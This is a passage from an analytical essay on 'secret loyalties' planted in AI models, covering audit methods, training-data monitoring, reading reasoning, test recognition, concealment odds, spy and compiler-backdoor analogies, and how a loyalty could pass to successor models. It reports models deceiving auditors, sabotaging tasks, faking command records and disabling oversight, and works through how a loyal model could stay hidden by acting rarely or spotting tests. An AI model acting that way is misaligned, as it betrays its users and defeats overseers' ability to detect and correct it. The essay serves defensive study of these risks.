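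A longer list of names would still be affordable to test. Testing 25 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination (the number Lamerton and Roger used with Petri), would take 50,000 conversations. Testing 100 names would take 200,000, and testing Banerjee's upper figure of 2,000 names would take 4 million. If each conversation cost a dollar, a figure chosen only for illustration, a large developer could afford even the 4 million. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search computationally prohibitive, but this seems too pessimistic for the short list unless the number of situations runs into many thousands. It easily might, since nobody can list all the circumstances in which a loyalty could activate.

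The audit will also produce false alarms. Testing the short list in 100 situations takes 2,500 comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of flagging an innocent combination, the auditor will have about 125 to look into. Rechecking those with more conversations would take little effort. Missed cases are a worse problem because the auditor will not know to recheck them. If a loyalty shows in only 5% of conversations, a test of 20 conversations will miss it more than a third of the time.

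A method from November 2026 could make audits less dependent on finding the situation that triggers a hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour they are looking for, but let only a small part of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it faster than a model that lacks it. The auditor needs a guess about the behaviour but doesn't have to know when it appears.

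The first test used five models, each of which misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish these models from harmless counterparts, but training only 5% of the weights distinguished every pair. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. A Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When 5% of its adjustable weights were trained, its score for this behaviour was 64% of the score after full training. Its score was zero for two behaviours it was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

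An auditor could prepare a set of examples for each name on the list and see which set the model learns suspiciously fast. Kane and colleagues did not try this. They tested seven of the *AuditBench* behaviours, which did not include the preference for Russia, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor would need to choose controls carefully, because a model with no planted loyalty might well learn to favour a famous politician faster than an obscure one if it has already learned more about him.

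### Training data as a kind of source code

Juniper found the unauthorised code in its firewalls while reviewing its own source code. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, which the developer holds and customers almost never see. A developer could review that data in the same way, looking for examples that teach the model to serve a particular person or group.

Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 conversations chosen at random from each of several training datasets and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of a dataset was poisoned, the monitor gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of them poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and that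 monitoring the data is the best first line of defence. Monitoring found poisoned conversations even though nobody had told the monitor about a principal, while interrogation failed completely.

But these were favourable conditions. The poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which is alarming whoever benefits, while a conversation that teaches a model to prefer one supplier in a close decision would not alarm anyone. The monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. At that rate, 60,000 conversations would produce about 1,200 false alarms, which a team could read, but a billion web documents would produce 20 million. If an attacker needs only a few hundred poisoned documents, as Anthropic's experiment suggests, they would be very hard to find among that many false alarms. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*,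 inspecting content is not enough by itself, because some planted traits survive filtering.

An investigator can also learn less about a model from its training data than about a program from its source code. An engineer who finds the line with a master password knows what it does. But someone reading the insecure code used in the emergent misalignment experiment had no reason to expect it to produce a model whose outputs advocated enslaving humans. Inspecting the finished model does not reveal where it was altered, either. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned examples become part of everything the model has learned. They want developers to keep records of their training data and its origins, as software companies routinely do for code, so that an investigator who suspects a loyalty can trace the examples to their source.

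### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model with a broad loyalty has to weigh its principal's interests at some point, and a monitor can read that reasoning if the model writes it down. Backdoored cryptographic products produce no such record, so cryptographers who studied Dual_EC_DRBG needed emails and leaked memos to learn anything about intent. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written and conclude that they were mainly trying to understand a scorer.

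This evidence has weaknesses. Those same agents had found a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. OpenAI said in September 2026 that reading a model's reasoning had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. Reading the reasoning works only as long as the text reflects the thinking that leads to the answer, and a developer can lose that connection by accident or give it up for a more capable model.

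A model with a narrow loyalty may not deliberate about it, in which case auditors would find nothing in its reasoning. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) distinguishes models that are in some sense aware of their hidden behaviour from models that may not be, such as those with a trigger backdoor. Lamerton and Roger started private notes for their models, and the notes revealed nothing, but this is weak evidence because those models do not normally reason in writing. Nobody has yet published a test of whether a model with a broad loyalty would reveal it in its reasoning.

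### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell an audit from real work can behave well during the audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes until the test ended. But Volkswagen's engineers had to specify the signs of a test in advance, and regulators could defeat the software by measuring emissions on the road. A capable model could recognise an audit from anything in a conversation that seemed artificial, and the auditor might not know which detail had revealed it.

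Even Lamerton and Roger's models had a simple form of test recognition. The activating conditions that Lamerton and Roger gave to Petri included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model. This may be part of why an auditor that knew the conditions still had trouble meeting them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that test recognition is a problem for any audit that relies on behaviour, including one that works through a list of principals.

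Prasanna and colleagues propose training a more trustworthy model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary questions, then auditing this "student" instead. They hope the student will pick up the hidden goal more readily than the skill of hiding it. They tested this on 14 *AuditBench* models, asking each model and its student directly about hidden goals. On average, the originals confessed in 22% of their answers and the students in 65%, with each student measured at the point in its training when it confessed most often. Another AI system, which did not know the hidden behaviour, read three of the answers and identified at least the general subject 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the originals.

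Students of a harmless model seldom made such confessions, so the training alone did not produce them. But the gains were much smaller when the student and the suspect started from different pre-trained models, or when the suspect had received the stronger kind of training against confessing. An outside auditor may not have a suitable student, since the best candidate is an earlier version of the suspect, which only the developer has. The student may also share the loyalty if someone tampered with the model before that version was made.

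Prasanna and colleagues write that no test model yet evades audits strategically and reliably. The *AuditBench* models deny their behaviour because they were trained to, without working out whether they are facing an auditor. The success rates in all these experiments therefore come from models that were not planning how to pass an audit.

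## How long a loyal model could stay hidden

The known compromised products stayed hidden for between 34 days and 50 years, so their average would predict very little about models. The reasons some lasted longer are more useful. Crypto AG's customers had almost nothing to notice when the NSA only listened to them, whereas the xz backdoor slowed logins on Freund's machine even though nobody was using it. A model with a broad loyalty is useful to its principal only if it acts on that loyalty, but it can choose how often to do so.

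### The odds of going unnoticed

Suppose that each time the model acts on its loyalty, there is a probability p that somebody notices and follows it up. The chance that a single act goes unnoticed is 1 − p. If the acts are independent, the chance that n of them all go unnoticed is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose the chance p that any one act is noticed is one in a million. The chance that nobody has noticed anything is still 99.99% after a hundred acts, but it falls to about 37% after a million and below 1% after five million. When p is small, the chance of staying hidden after n acts is very close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Acting half as often therefore protects the secret about as much as halving the risk of each act.

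Concealment time also depends on how fast the acts accumulate. If p, the chance that any one act is noticed, is one in a million, the chance of remaining unnoticed falls to 50% after about 693,000 acts. A model that handled 100 million conversations a day and slanted one in a thousand would reach that point in about a week. If it slanted only ten a day, it would take about 190 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p.

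Acting rarely limits what a loyal model can do for its principal. Ten slanted answers a day are too few to sway an election, but they could be enough to put a single flaw in a weapon's software. Loyalties that need only a few valuable acts therefore have the best chance of staying hidden. But people tend to check valuable decisions more carefully, so p is probably higher for a weapons contract than for an order of office chairs.

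### When the acts are not independent

Copies of a model have the same weights, so what hides one act will often hide the others. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero, because the model's disguise is perfect, or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that a million acts all go unnoticed rises from 37% to about 57%. The formula can therefore make exposure look more likely than it is.

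Exposure can be far more likely than it looks when each act is judged separately, because acts that look harmless on their own may form a pattern. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two equally good suppliers. An honest model would pick each half the time, while the loyal one picks its principal's supplier 52% of the time. Nobody could object to any single choice. But over 10,000 choices, the standard deviation of an honest model's share is half a percentage point, so an excess of two points is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries. To notice the excess, someone has to collect the records in one place and think of counting how often that supplier was chosen. The model could hide better by halving its slant, because the analyst would then need four times as many records to be equally sure.

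An auditor can also run the same model many times from the same starting point. If a staged situation reveals the loyalty once in 1,000 runs, 5,000 runs will miss it less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes independence too, but a model that recognises the situation as staged may behave well in all 5,000 runs. In that case, the auditor would have done better to try 5,000 different situations. However, the auditor needs to find the loyalty only once, because every identical copy of the model has it, whereas catching one disloyal employee reveals little about their colleagues.

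### Inspection, testing and time in service

How long a compromise lasts also depends on who can examine the product and for how long.

| | Cipher machine | xz Utils | Model offered only over the internet | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can look inside** | Buyers who take one apart | Anyone | The developer and people it admits | Anyone |
| **Who tests it** | A few government experts | Engineers in many organisations | Users and auditors, mostly from outside | Users, auditors and independent researchers |
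| **Time in service** | Many years | Many years, with updates | Often months as the leading model | No fixed end |
| **Later examination** | Needs a surviving machine | Old versions remain available | Needs the developer to keep the weights | Needs only one saved copy |

A popular model has far more users than any cipher machine had, but most of them see only their own conversations and are not looking for a hidden loyalty. Users are good at noticing visibly odd behavior, and did notice when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views, but millions of them could miss a slight preference for one supplier.

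Stored copies of a model leave the attacker at risk of exposure even if the model never acts again. The weights don't change in storage, so an investigator in 2030 could use the tools of 2030 on a model that left service in 2026. The model's training could not have prepared it for methods that nobody had yet invented. A late discovery may not help the victims, just as the public proof about Crypto AG did not help its victims, and the weights alone would not show what the model had done in service. Still, the prospect of discovery might deter a principal who expects to be within reach of a court.

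Governments kept cipher machines for years, but a leading AI model may be overtaken within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Businesses often keep using an older model after its successor appears, and militaries may keep one even longer in a system that took a year to approve. Even so, an attacker may need far less time than Crypto AG's 50 years. About three-quarters of the software exploits in RAND's study lasted more than a year and a half. If loyalties proved equally hard to find, most would stay hidden for longer than their model led the market.

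Short service also limits how long a loyal model can wait before acting. A human spy can lie low for several years and then resume, but a model that did the same would probably be out of use by then. For its influence to last longer, the loyalty would have to pass to a successor, and each new training run gives the developer another chance to find it or remove it by accident. Developers also keep training some models after release. That training could remove a loyalty before anyone detected it, and the principal would then gain nothing from its having stayed secret.

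### Three spies in American intelligence

A backdoored product that waits for its operator is a poor guide to how long a model could stay hidden if it decides for itself which risks to take. People who spy on the institutions they work for are a closer comparison, because they make such decisions all the time.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence, first spied for Moscow in November 1979. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, a little over 21 years later. He spied for only about nine of those years, in three separate periods, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. He stopped in 1981 after his wife found him in their basement reading a message from Soviet military intelligence. He started again in 1985 and stopped in December 1991. Hanssen said guilt had made him stop, but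 the inspectors were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew a new mole hunt was starting. Apart from one failed approach in 1993, he remained inactive until 1999.

Those gaps probably helped Hanssen, but he was often reckless. In the 1993 approach he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent and gave the alias he had used with the KGB. The Russians thought it was a provocation and complained to Washington, and the FBI investigated without identifying him. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, but the supervisor dismissed it. The FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. It turned to Hanssen in late 2000, after receiving information that identified him.

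Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nearly nine years, from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) found that by the autumn of 1986 the CIA knew that as many as 30 American operations involving Soviet sources had been compromised or run into trouble. But investigators could not tell whether a person, a bug or poor tradecraft was responsible, and the KGB fed them false explanations.

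In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. The investigator found three suspicious currency transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads. The money eventually made Ames the focus of the inquiry, but he was not arrested until more than four years after the colleague's report.

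Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for nearly 17 years. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, before she joined the agency, and the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) recounts that she memorised secrets at work, typed them up at home and gave them to her handler on encrypted disks. She also passed a polygraph test.

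In 1996 a colleague with a "gut feeling" about Montes told a security officer that she might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that FBI surveillance operatives later filmed her making calls from pay phones although she had a mobile phone in her purse.

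In all three cases, somebody had noticed something years before the arrest. A loyal model's users might likewise report strange advice and hear nothing more, so p has to include the chance that somebody acts on the report. p also depends on the employer's security as well as the spy's care. Hanssen lasted longer than Montes even though she was much more careful, and the Office of the Inspector General attributed his survival mainly to the FBI's poor security. The same loyal model could last years instead of a few weeks if the office using it ignored complaints rather than investigating them.

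### The less famous cases

Hanssen, Ames and Montes are famous partly because they went undetected for so long. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers many more cases. It uses public sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences after 1947, grouped by when they began.

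| Began | Intercepted before passing anything | Less than 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 (68 people) | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 (74 people) | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 (67 people) | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Across the whole period, 56 of the 209 spied for five years or more, and 54 never passed any information. Anyone who uses Hanssen's career to predict how long a loyal model could stay hidden is therefore starting from an extreme case, even among human spies.

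Herbig calls the falling share of long careers heartening for counterespionage. Recent start dates may explain some of the fall, as they do with the software compromises, because someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015. A change in the mix of offences may also have contributed. Classic espionage, in which someone passes secrets to a foreign government, accounted for 94% of the earliest group but 78% of the latest, which included more leaks to the press. Press leaks are hard to keep secret for five years because publication reveals them.

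The data also leave out undetected spies, as Taylor and Snow (2010) acknowledge of their own collection of American cases. An earlier report in Herbig's series, quoted by History News Network, adds that classified government records contain further espionage cases that researchers cannot see. The share of spies who last five years could be much higher than 27%, and nobody outside government can say by how much.

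### Whether an AI insider is like a human one

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network published their memo to the US government in June 2026. It starts from the official idea of an insider as someone who uses authorised access in a way that harms national security, intentionally or not. Models increasingly have such access. They note that some models now run on classified military networks, and that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users.

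Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done or tried to disable oversight. They compare this to human insiders, such as Hanssen, who hid their actions for decades. They acknowledge that a model may not behave in use as it does in an artificial test. They discuss misaligned models, not hidden principals, but their argument is based on access and actions, so it applies just as well if someone implanted the goal.

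Pistillo and colleagues are right about the damage, since a stolen war plan is equally useful to an enemy whether a person or a program took it. The comparison with a human spy is weaker when it comes to how long a model could stay hidden. A developer can make 10,000 copies of a model, offer each one a different chance to sell secrets and see how many accept, which the FBI could not do with Hanssen. Unless the developer gives it a memory, the model also starts each test with no record of the others, whereas an employee who had just been through one suspicious offer would be wary of the next. Pistillo and colleagues themselves recommend testing models adversarially in conditions like those of their intended use, which no employer could do to its staff on a similar scale.

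Investigators can also examine part of what happens inside a model. A probe trained on a model's activations measures part of the computation that produces the answer, whereas the polygraph that Montes passed measures bodily reactions such as sweating, which are only loosely connected to lying. Researchers have not yet shown that probes can catch a broad loyalty, but they can improve them on models with planted loyalties, where they know the right answer, while counterintelligence officers have no supply of confirmed spies to practise on.

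A human spy can draw suspicion by buying a house or a Jaguar, or be reported by a brother-in-law, but a model has no personal spending or relatives to expose it. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that governments already vet employees and monitor their use of classified networks, while equivalent programmes for models do not yet exist, so they think the risk from AI may currently be higher than the risk from people. The ability to copy a model and test it thousands of times will shorten its concealment only if somebody runs the tests. The FBI had a comparable advantage over Hanssen, who regularly searched its computer system for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation. The system could have produced a record of those searches, but the FBI didn't review such records unless someone had already made an allegation.

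## How far a loyalty could spread and whether successors would inherit it

Robert Hanssen could betray only the secrets that one FBI agent could get hold of, while a model with an implanted loyalty could be in use in thousands of offices at once. The harm it does depends on three parts of its reach: how many people use it, what it can do to each of them and how long its influence lasts. A compromise can have a lot of one and little of another.

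### Users, powers and persistence

Crypto AG had customers in more than 120 countries by the highest count, and some of them relied on its weak machines for decades. But the machines gave the NSA little power over each customer. They let it read a foreign ministry's messages, but not redirect the ministry's payments or delete its files. Staffing also limits how many customers an operator can exploit. The SolarWinds intruders pursued only a small fraction of the customers who installed the tainted update. They may not have been interested in the rest, but breaking into even a thousand networks by hand would have taken far more people.

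A model with an implanted loyalty can exploit victims itself, so the number it can target grows with the number of copies running. The harm it can do to each victim depends on its tasks and permissions. A model loyal to a foreign government could do little for that government while answering baggage questions for an airline. If a defence contractor let the same model manage its servers, the model could copy designs or weaken the access controls.

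| | Users | Powers over each user | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto AG machine** | Governments that bought a weak one | Reading messages | Until the customer replaces it |
| **SolarWinds Orion update** | Under 18,000 customers | Entry to the customer's network | Until the customer removes the code and any further access the intruders set up |
| **Model offered over the internet** | Everyone the developer serves | Whatever the user's permissions allow | Until the developer withdraws it, though its work remains |
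| **Model with downloadable weights** | Anyone who has a copy | Whatever the user's permissions allow | As long as anyone keeps running a copy |

Published figures mostly count users, the easiest part of reach to measure. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They add that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The contract figure is now three years old, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has since passed 1.3 million users. These numbers don't measure how many employees only ask for help with an email and how many let a model act on a classified network.

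The share of code that models write is a better sign of their power, because code keeps running after the conversation ends. Banerjee and Aarne report that AI generated 25–30% of new code at major technology companies. The share is now much higher at AI companies. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure does not show how carefully people checked the code.

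### What limits the spread

The Soviet Union and China made their own ciphers, so Crypto AG's weak machines never reached them. Rival states will probably avoid each other's most capable AI models too, and sellers may refuse to sell to them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the coup report's lead author said that withholding very powerful AI from adversaries might be the default for national security reasons. He expected China to develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. A loyalty in an American model would then reach mainly the United States and its allies.

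This would frustrate an intelligence agency that wanted to spy on its main rival, but it would not protect a country from the head of one of its own AI companies, who could seize power without influencing any computers abroad.

Competition between vendors also limits how many users one loyalty can reach. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. But Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty in 10% of military systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Several suppliers can also build their products on the same underlying model. If that model had a secret loyalty, a government that bought from several of them to spread its risk would get the same loyalty from each. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, which would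 make it more likely that suppliers share a model.

The variety of equipment that armed forces use might do more to limit the spread of a loyalty. Davidson imagines hundreds of specialised AI systems running hundreds of different pieces of equipment, rather than a general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot directly. A loyal general-purpose model that helped design these systems would have to build the loyalty, or some hidden means of control, into one after another. Military contractors could have people or less powerful AIs check the designs for obvious flaws. Davidson thinks a plotter could find this very hard, but he isn't sure.

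Once someone discovers a loyalty, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from all users within hours. Crypto AG could not have recalled its machines that quickly. A developer that has published its model's weights can only warn people, because it has no control over their copies. If the model is on a classified military network, the developer would need the military's help to remove it.

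Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has done. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the poisoned coding agent has written nearly all new American code by the time its developer discovers the tampering. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so the government and private companies rewrite years of infrastructure. The loyal model's influence would last even longer if the model had also helped train its successor.

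### Thompson's self-copying compiler

Computer security has a famous example of a flaw that passes from one version of a program to the next. A compiler translates source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, into instructions a computer can run. A compiler is also a program, and its developers usually use the old version to build the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to exploit this practice.

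Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered its compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found that change, so he made another that added both changes to the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source code. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. After that, a programmer could read every line of both programs, find nothing wrong, compile them again and still get rigged versions.

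The programmer Russ Cox obtained the original files from Thompson and ran them for *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). They contain 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and date from no later than June 1975. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the rigged compiler. A bug added one byte to the copied text each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that it was growing. They eventually broke the copying and got a clean compiler, although Thompson says they never worked out what had been wrong.

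The idea has also been used outside the laboratory. In 2009, researchers identified a worm called Induc that attacked the compiler for the Delphi programming language, so that programs built with that compiler carried the worm.

### Wheeler's check with a second compiler

Thompson's attack leaves no trace in the source code, but a customer with a second compiler can still detect it. Wheeler (2010) describes this method in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and credits the idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer.

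Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s. Let T be a different compiler that someone else made, and write c(s, X) for the program that results from compiling s with compiler X. The check has these steps:

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself, but a rigged compiler can pass too.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B, so that B = c(s, T).
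3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit for bit.

B and A usually consist of different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if A is honest, both do exactly what s specifies, so they must translate any given source code in the same way. When the source code is s, A produces a copy of itself, and B must produce the same thing:

c(s, B) = c(s, A) = A.

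If A contains Thompson's changes, it has extra instructions that c(s, B) lacks, so the comparison fails. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this compilation. To pass every such check, an attacker would have to corrupt A and every compiler that anyone might use to test it.

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) contains a formal proof of the method and demonstrations on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. The method works because its last step only checks whether two files are identical. Wheeler points out that this is extremely easy, while checking whether two different programs always behave the same way is extremely difficult. Compilation has to give the same result every time for the check to work, and a match shows only that the compiler corresponds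 to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to make sure it is harmless.

### How one model could pass a loyalty to the next

Davidson's path to a coup depends on a similar inheritance, with AI models in place of compilers. Forethought illustrates it with an invented character, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that openly answer only to him, then orders those systems to make all future ones secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't find the loyalty, because the project's systems have become far more capable than anyone else's. Soon the army is using drones and tanks that are secretly loyal to Reeves.

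Reeves needs no human accomplices after the first step. Crypto AG's owners depended on engineers who might find the weaknesses and fix them, as Frutiger did. A model that helps develop its successor could influence it by writing training examples, grading answers, filtering data or changing the training code. It could also help write the tests the successor must pass.

All of this has to go through a training process that other people and programs can watch. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says that employees might run their own tests, some with tools that examine the model's internals, and that the company would have records of its training data, not all of which a plotter might be able to delete. He thinks the risk of being caught might deter a company until quite late in AI's development. He also recommends keeping the tests secret from the people who shape a model's behaviour, because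 anyone who can read the tests can train a model to pass them.

These safeguards depend on who operates them. If AI systems write the training data, check it and investigate anything suspicious, a loyalty shared by all of them could defeat every safeguard at once. Reeves's position depends on having replaced nearly everyone who might object, so it matters how much of the research people still do.

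The laboratories say people still do or supervise most AI research and development, but that their share is shrinking quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which makes the ratings weak evidence of how far those models can be relied on. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set its research priorities.

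Neither company is close to Reeves's position. But a loyal model could affect a successor without leading the research. It might only need to write some of the training examples, as long as nobody noticed what the successor would learn from them.

### Whether planted behaviour survives more training

Developers often make a new version of a model by training an existing one further. A loyalty in the existing model carries over if it survives that training. A successor trained from random weights doesn't inherit the loyalty automatically and would have to learn it during its own training.

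Experiments suggest that implanted behaviour can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors activated by triggers, then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors often persisted, especially in the largest models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned pre-training data, and three of the four kinds of planted behaviour they tested were still measurable after post-training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) identifies a related risk for developers who download a backdoored model. The backdoor can remain even after they train the model on clean data.

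These experiments mostly tested fixed responses to triggers. Ordinary training may not remove such a response because the trigger never appears in training. A broad loyalty would affect many more situations, so further training would have more chances to weaken it. But a model that understood the purpose of the training might behave well throughout and keep its loyalty. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger.

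A loyalty might also pass to a new model through data that looks harmless. In a study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that favored owls write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls more. The preference transferred when both models had started from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues (2026) transferred a preference for the United Kingdom between different families of models, even after removing every explicit reference to the country from the training data.

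A liking for owls or Britain is much simpler than a disposition to serve someone secretly. But these experiments weaken the reply that people can watch training, since a reviewer could read every example and still miss what they taught. They also suggest that a model might pass on a preference simply because its developer used its answers to train another model.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested Thompson's idea on three experimental coding agents that repeatedly attempt a set of test tasks and use the results to improve their own software. Under some conditions, poisoned test tasks led later versions of the agents to write insecure code in ordinary work. This contamination often persisted after further rounds with clean tasks.

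The attack was unreliable, however. It failed with some kinds of flaw and some models, and one of the three agents became vulnerable only after Roesner and Kohno had changed its internal instructions, which a real attacker could not have done. The agents also changed only the software and written instructions around the underlying model, not its weights. A person can read that software and those instructions, so the contamination would be easier to find than a loyalty in a new model's weights. The experiment shows that an agent can pass on a bad habit when it improves itself, but it did not involve an agent that was trying to do so.

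### Where the compiler comparison fails

Thompson's program copied fixed text into each new compiler, and every copy was exact apart from the one-byte bug. A loyal model can't copy its loyalty directly into the weights of a successor trained from scratch. It has to influence the successor's training, and misgeneralisation could distort the loyalty each time.

Even a small chance of losing a loyalty at each generation would compound over several. If each new model had an independent 80% chance of inheriting a usable loyalty, the chance of it lasting through five generations would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, and the chances would probably not be independent, because a method that worked once might well work again.

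Thompson's compiler recognised its targets by looking for particular lines of text, so the copying would have stopped if programmers had rewritten those lines. A loyal model could adapt to a redesigned training process. If it had access to its successor, it could also test whether the loyalty had taken hold and try again if it hadn't, though each extra attempt would leave more records for someone to find.

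Defenders also lack a cheap equivalent of Wheeler's check for models. A company could train the successor a second time, with an independent model doing the work that the suspect model had done. But Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, so few companies would do this routinely. The two successors would also have different weights even if both were honest, because the independent model would have written different examples and given different grades. The company would then have to decide whether two complicated systems behave in the same way, a problem that Wheeler's method avoids.

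Another option is to repeat the original training exactly, with the same data and code. This is hard because large training runs involve tiny rounding differences that can build up. Even a perfect match would prove only that the recorded data and code had produced the model. Somebody would then have to read an enormous collection of training data, some of it possibly written by the suspect, whereas with a compiler they could read the source code.

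The makers of the Go programming language avoid Thompson's problem in another way. As *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* explains, they build each version of their compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to a version written in a different language. Anyone can repeat the whole chain. An AI company can't cheaply retrain its whole chain of models, but it could keep an old model from before AI did much of the company's research, and use it to check training data and grade answers. The old model would be less likely to share a recent loyalty, but it would also be less capable than the models it was checking and might miss what they had done.

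## How people, contact and consequences could expose a loyal model

Crypto AG's secret came out through people and documents, not through inspection of its machines. A loyal model could also be exposed without anyone finding the loyalty in its weights. Far fewer people might be in a position to reveal it, but the model would leave records that a cipher machine never left.

### How many people have to keep the secret

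A front company needs people for as long as it trades. For decades, Crypto AG's owners needed cooperative managers and technical staff, and officials in two governments. Implanting a loyalty might take a few people a few months, and after that the model itself would do much to hide it.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how much the number of people matters. He wanted to show that some alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have collapsed long ago. He assumes that each of N people who know a secret has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it in a given year is

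φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses φ as the yearly rate of leaks, so the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

The secret's expected life is 1/φ years. When Np is small, φ is very close to Np, so halving the number of people who know roughly doubles the expected life.

To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least a half by the time each came out. One was PRISM, the NSA's surveillance programme. With 30,000 people and six years, it gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million. These rates lead to very different predictions:

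| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 250 | 50 | 5% | 95% |

At the lowest rate, 250 people could expect to keep a secret for nearly 1,000 years, and at the highest for about 17, so we can't use the formula to tell whether it was normal or lucky that Crypto AG's secret lasted so long. But for a plot of five people, both rates give a small risk of exposure.

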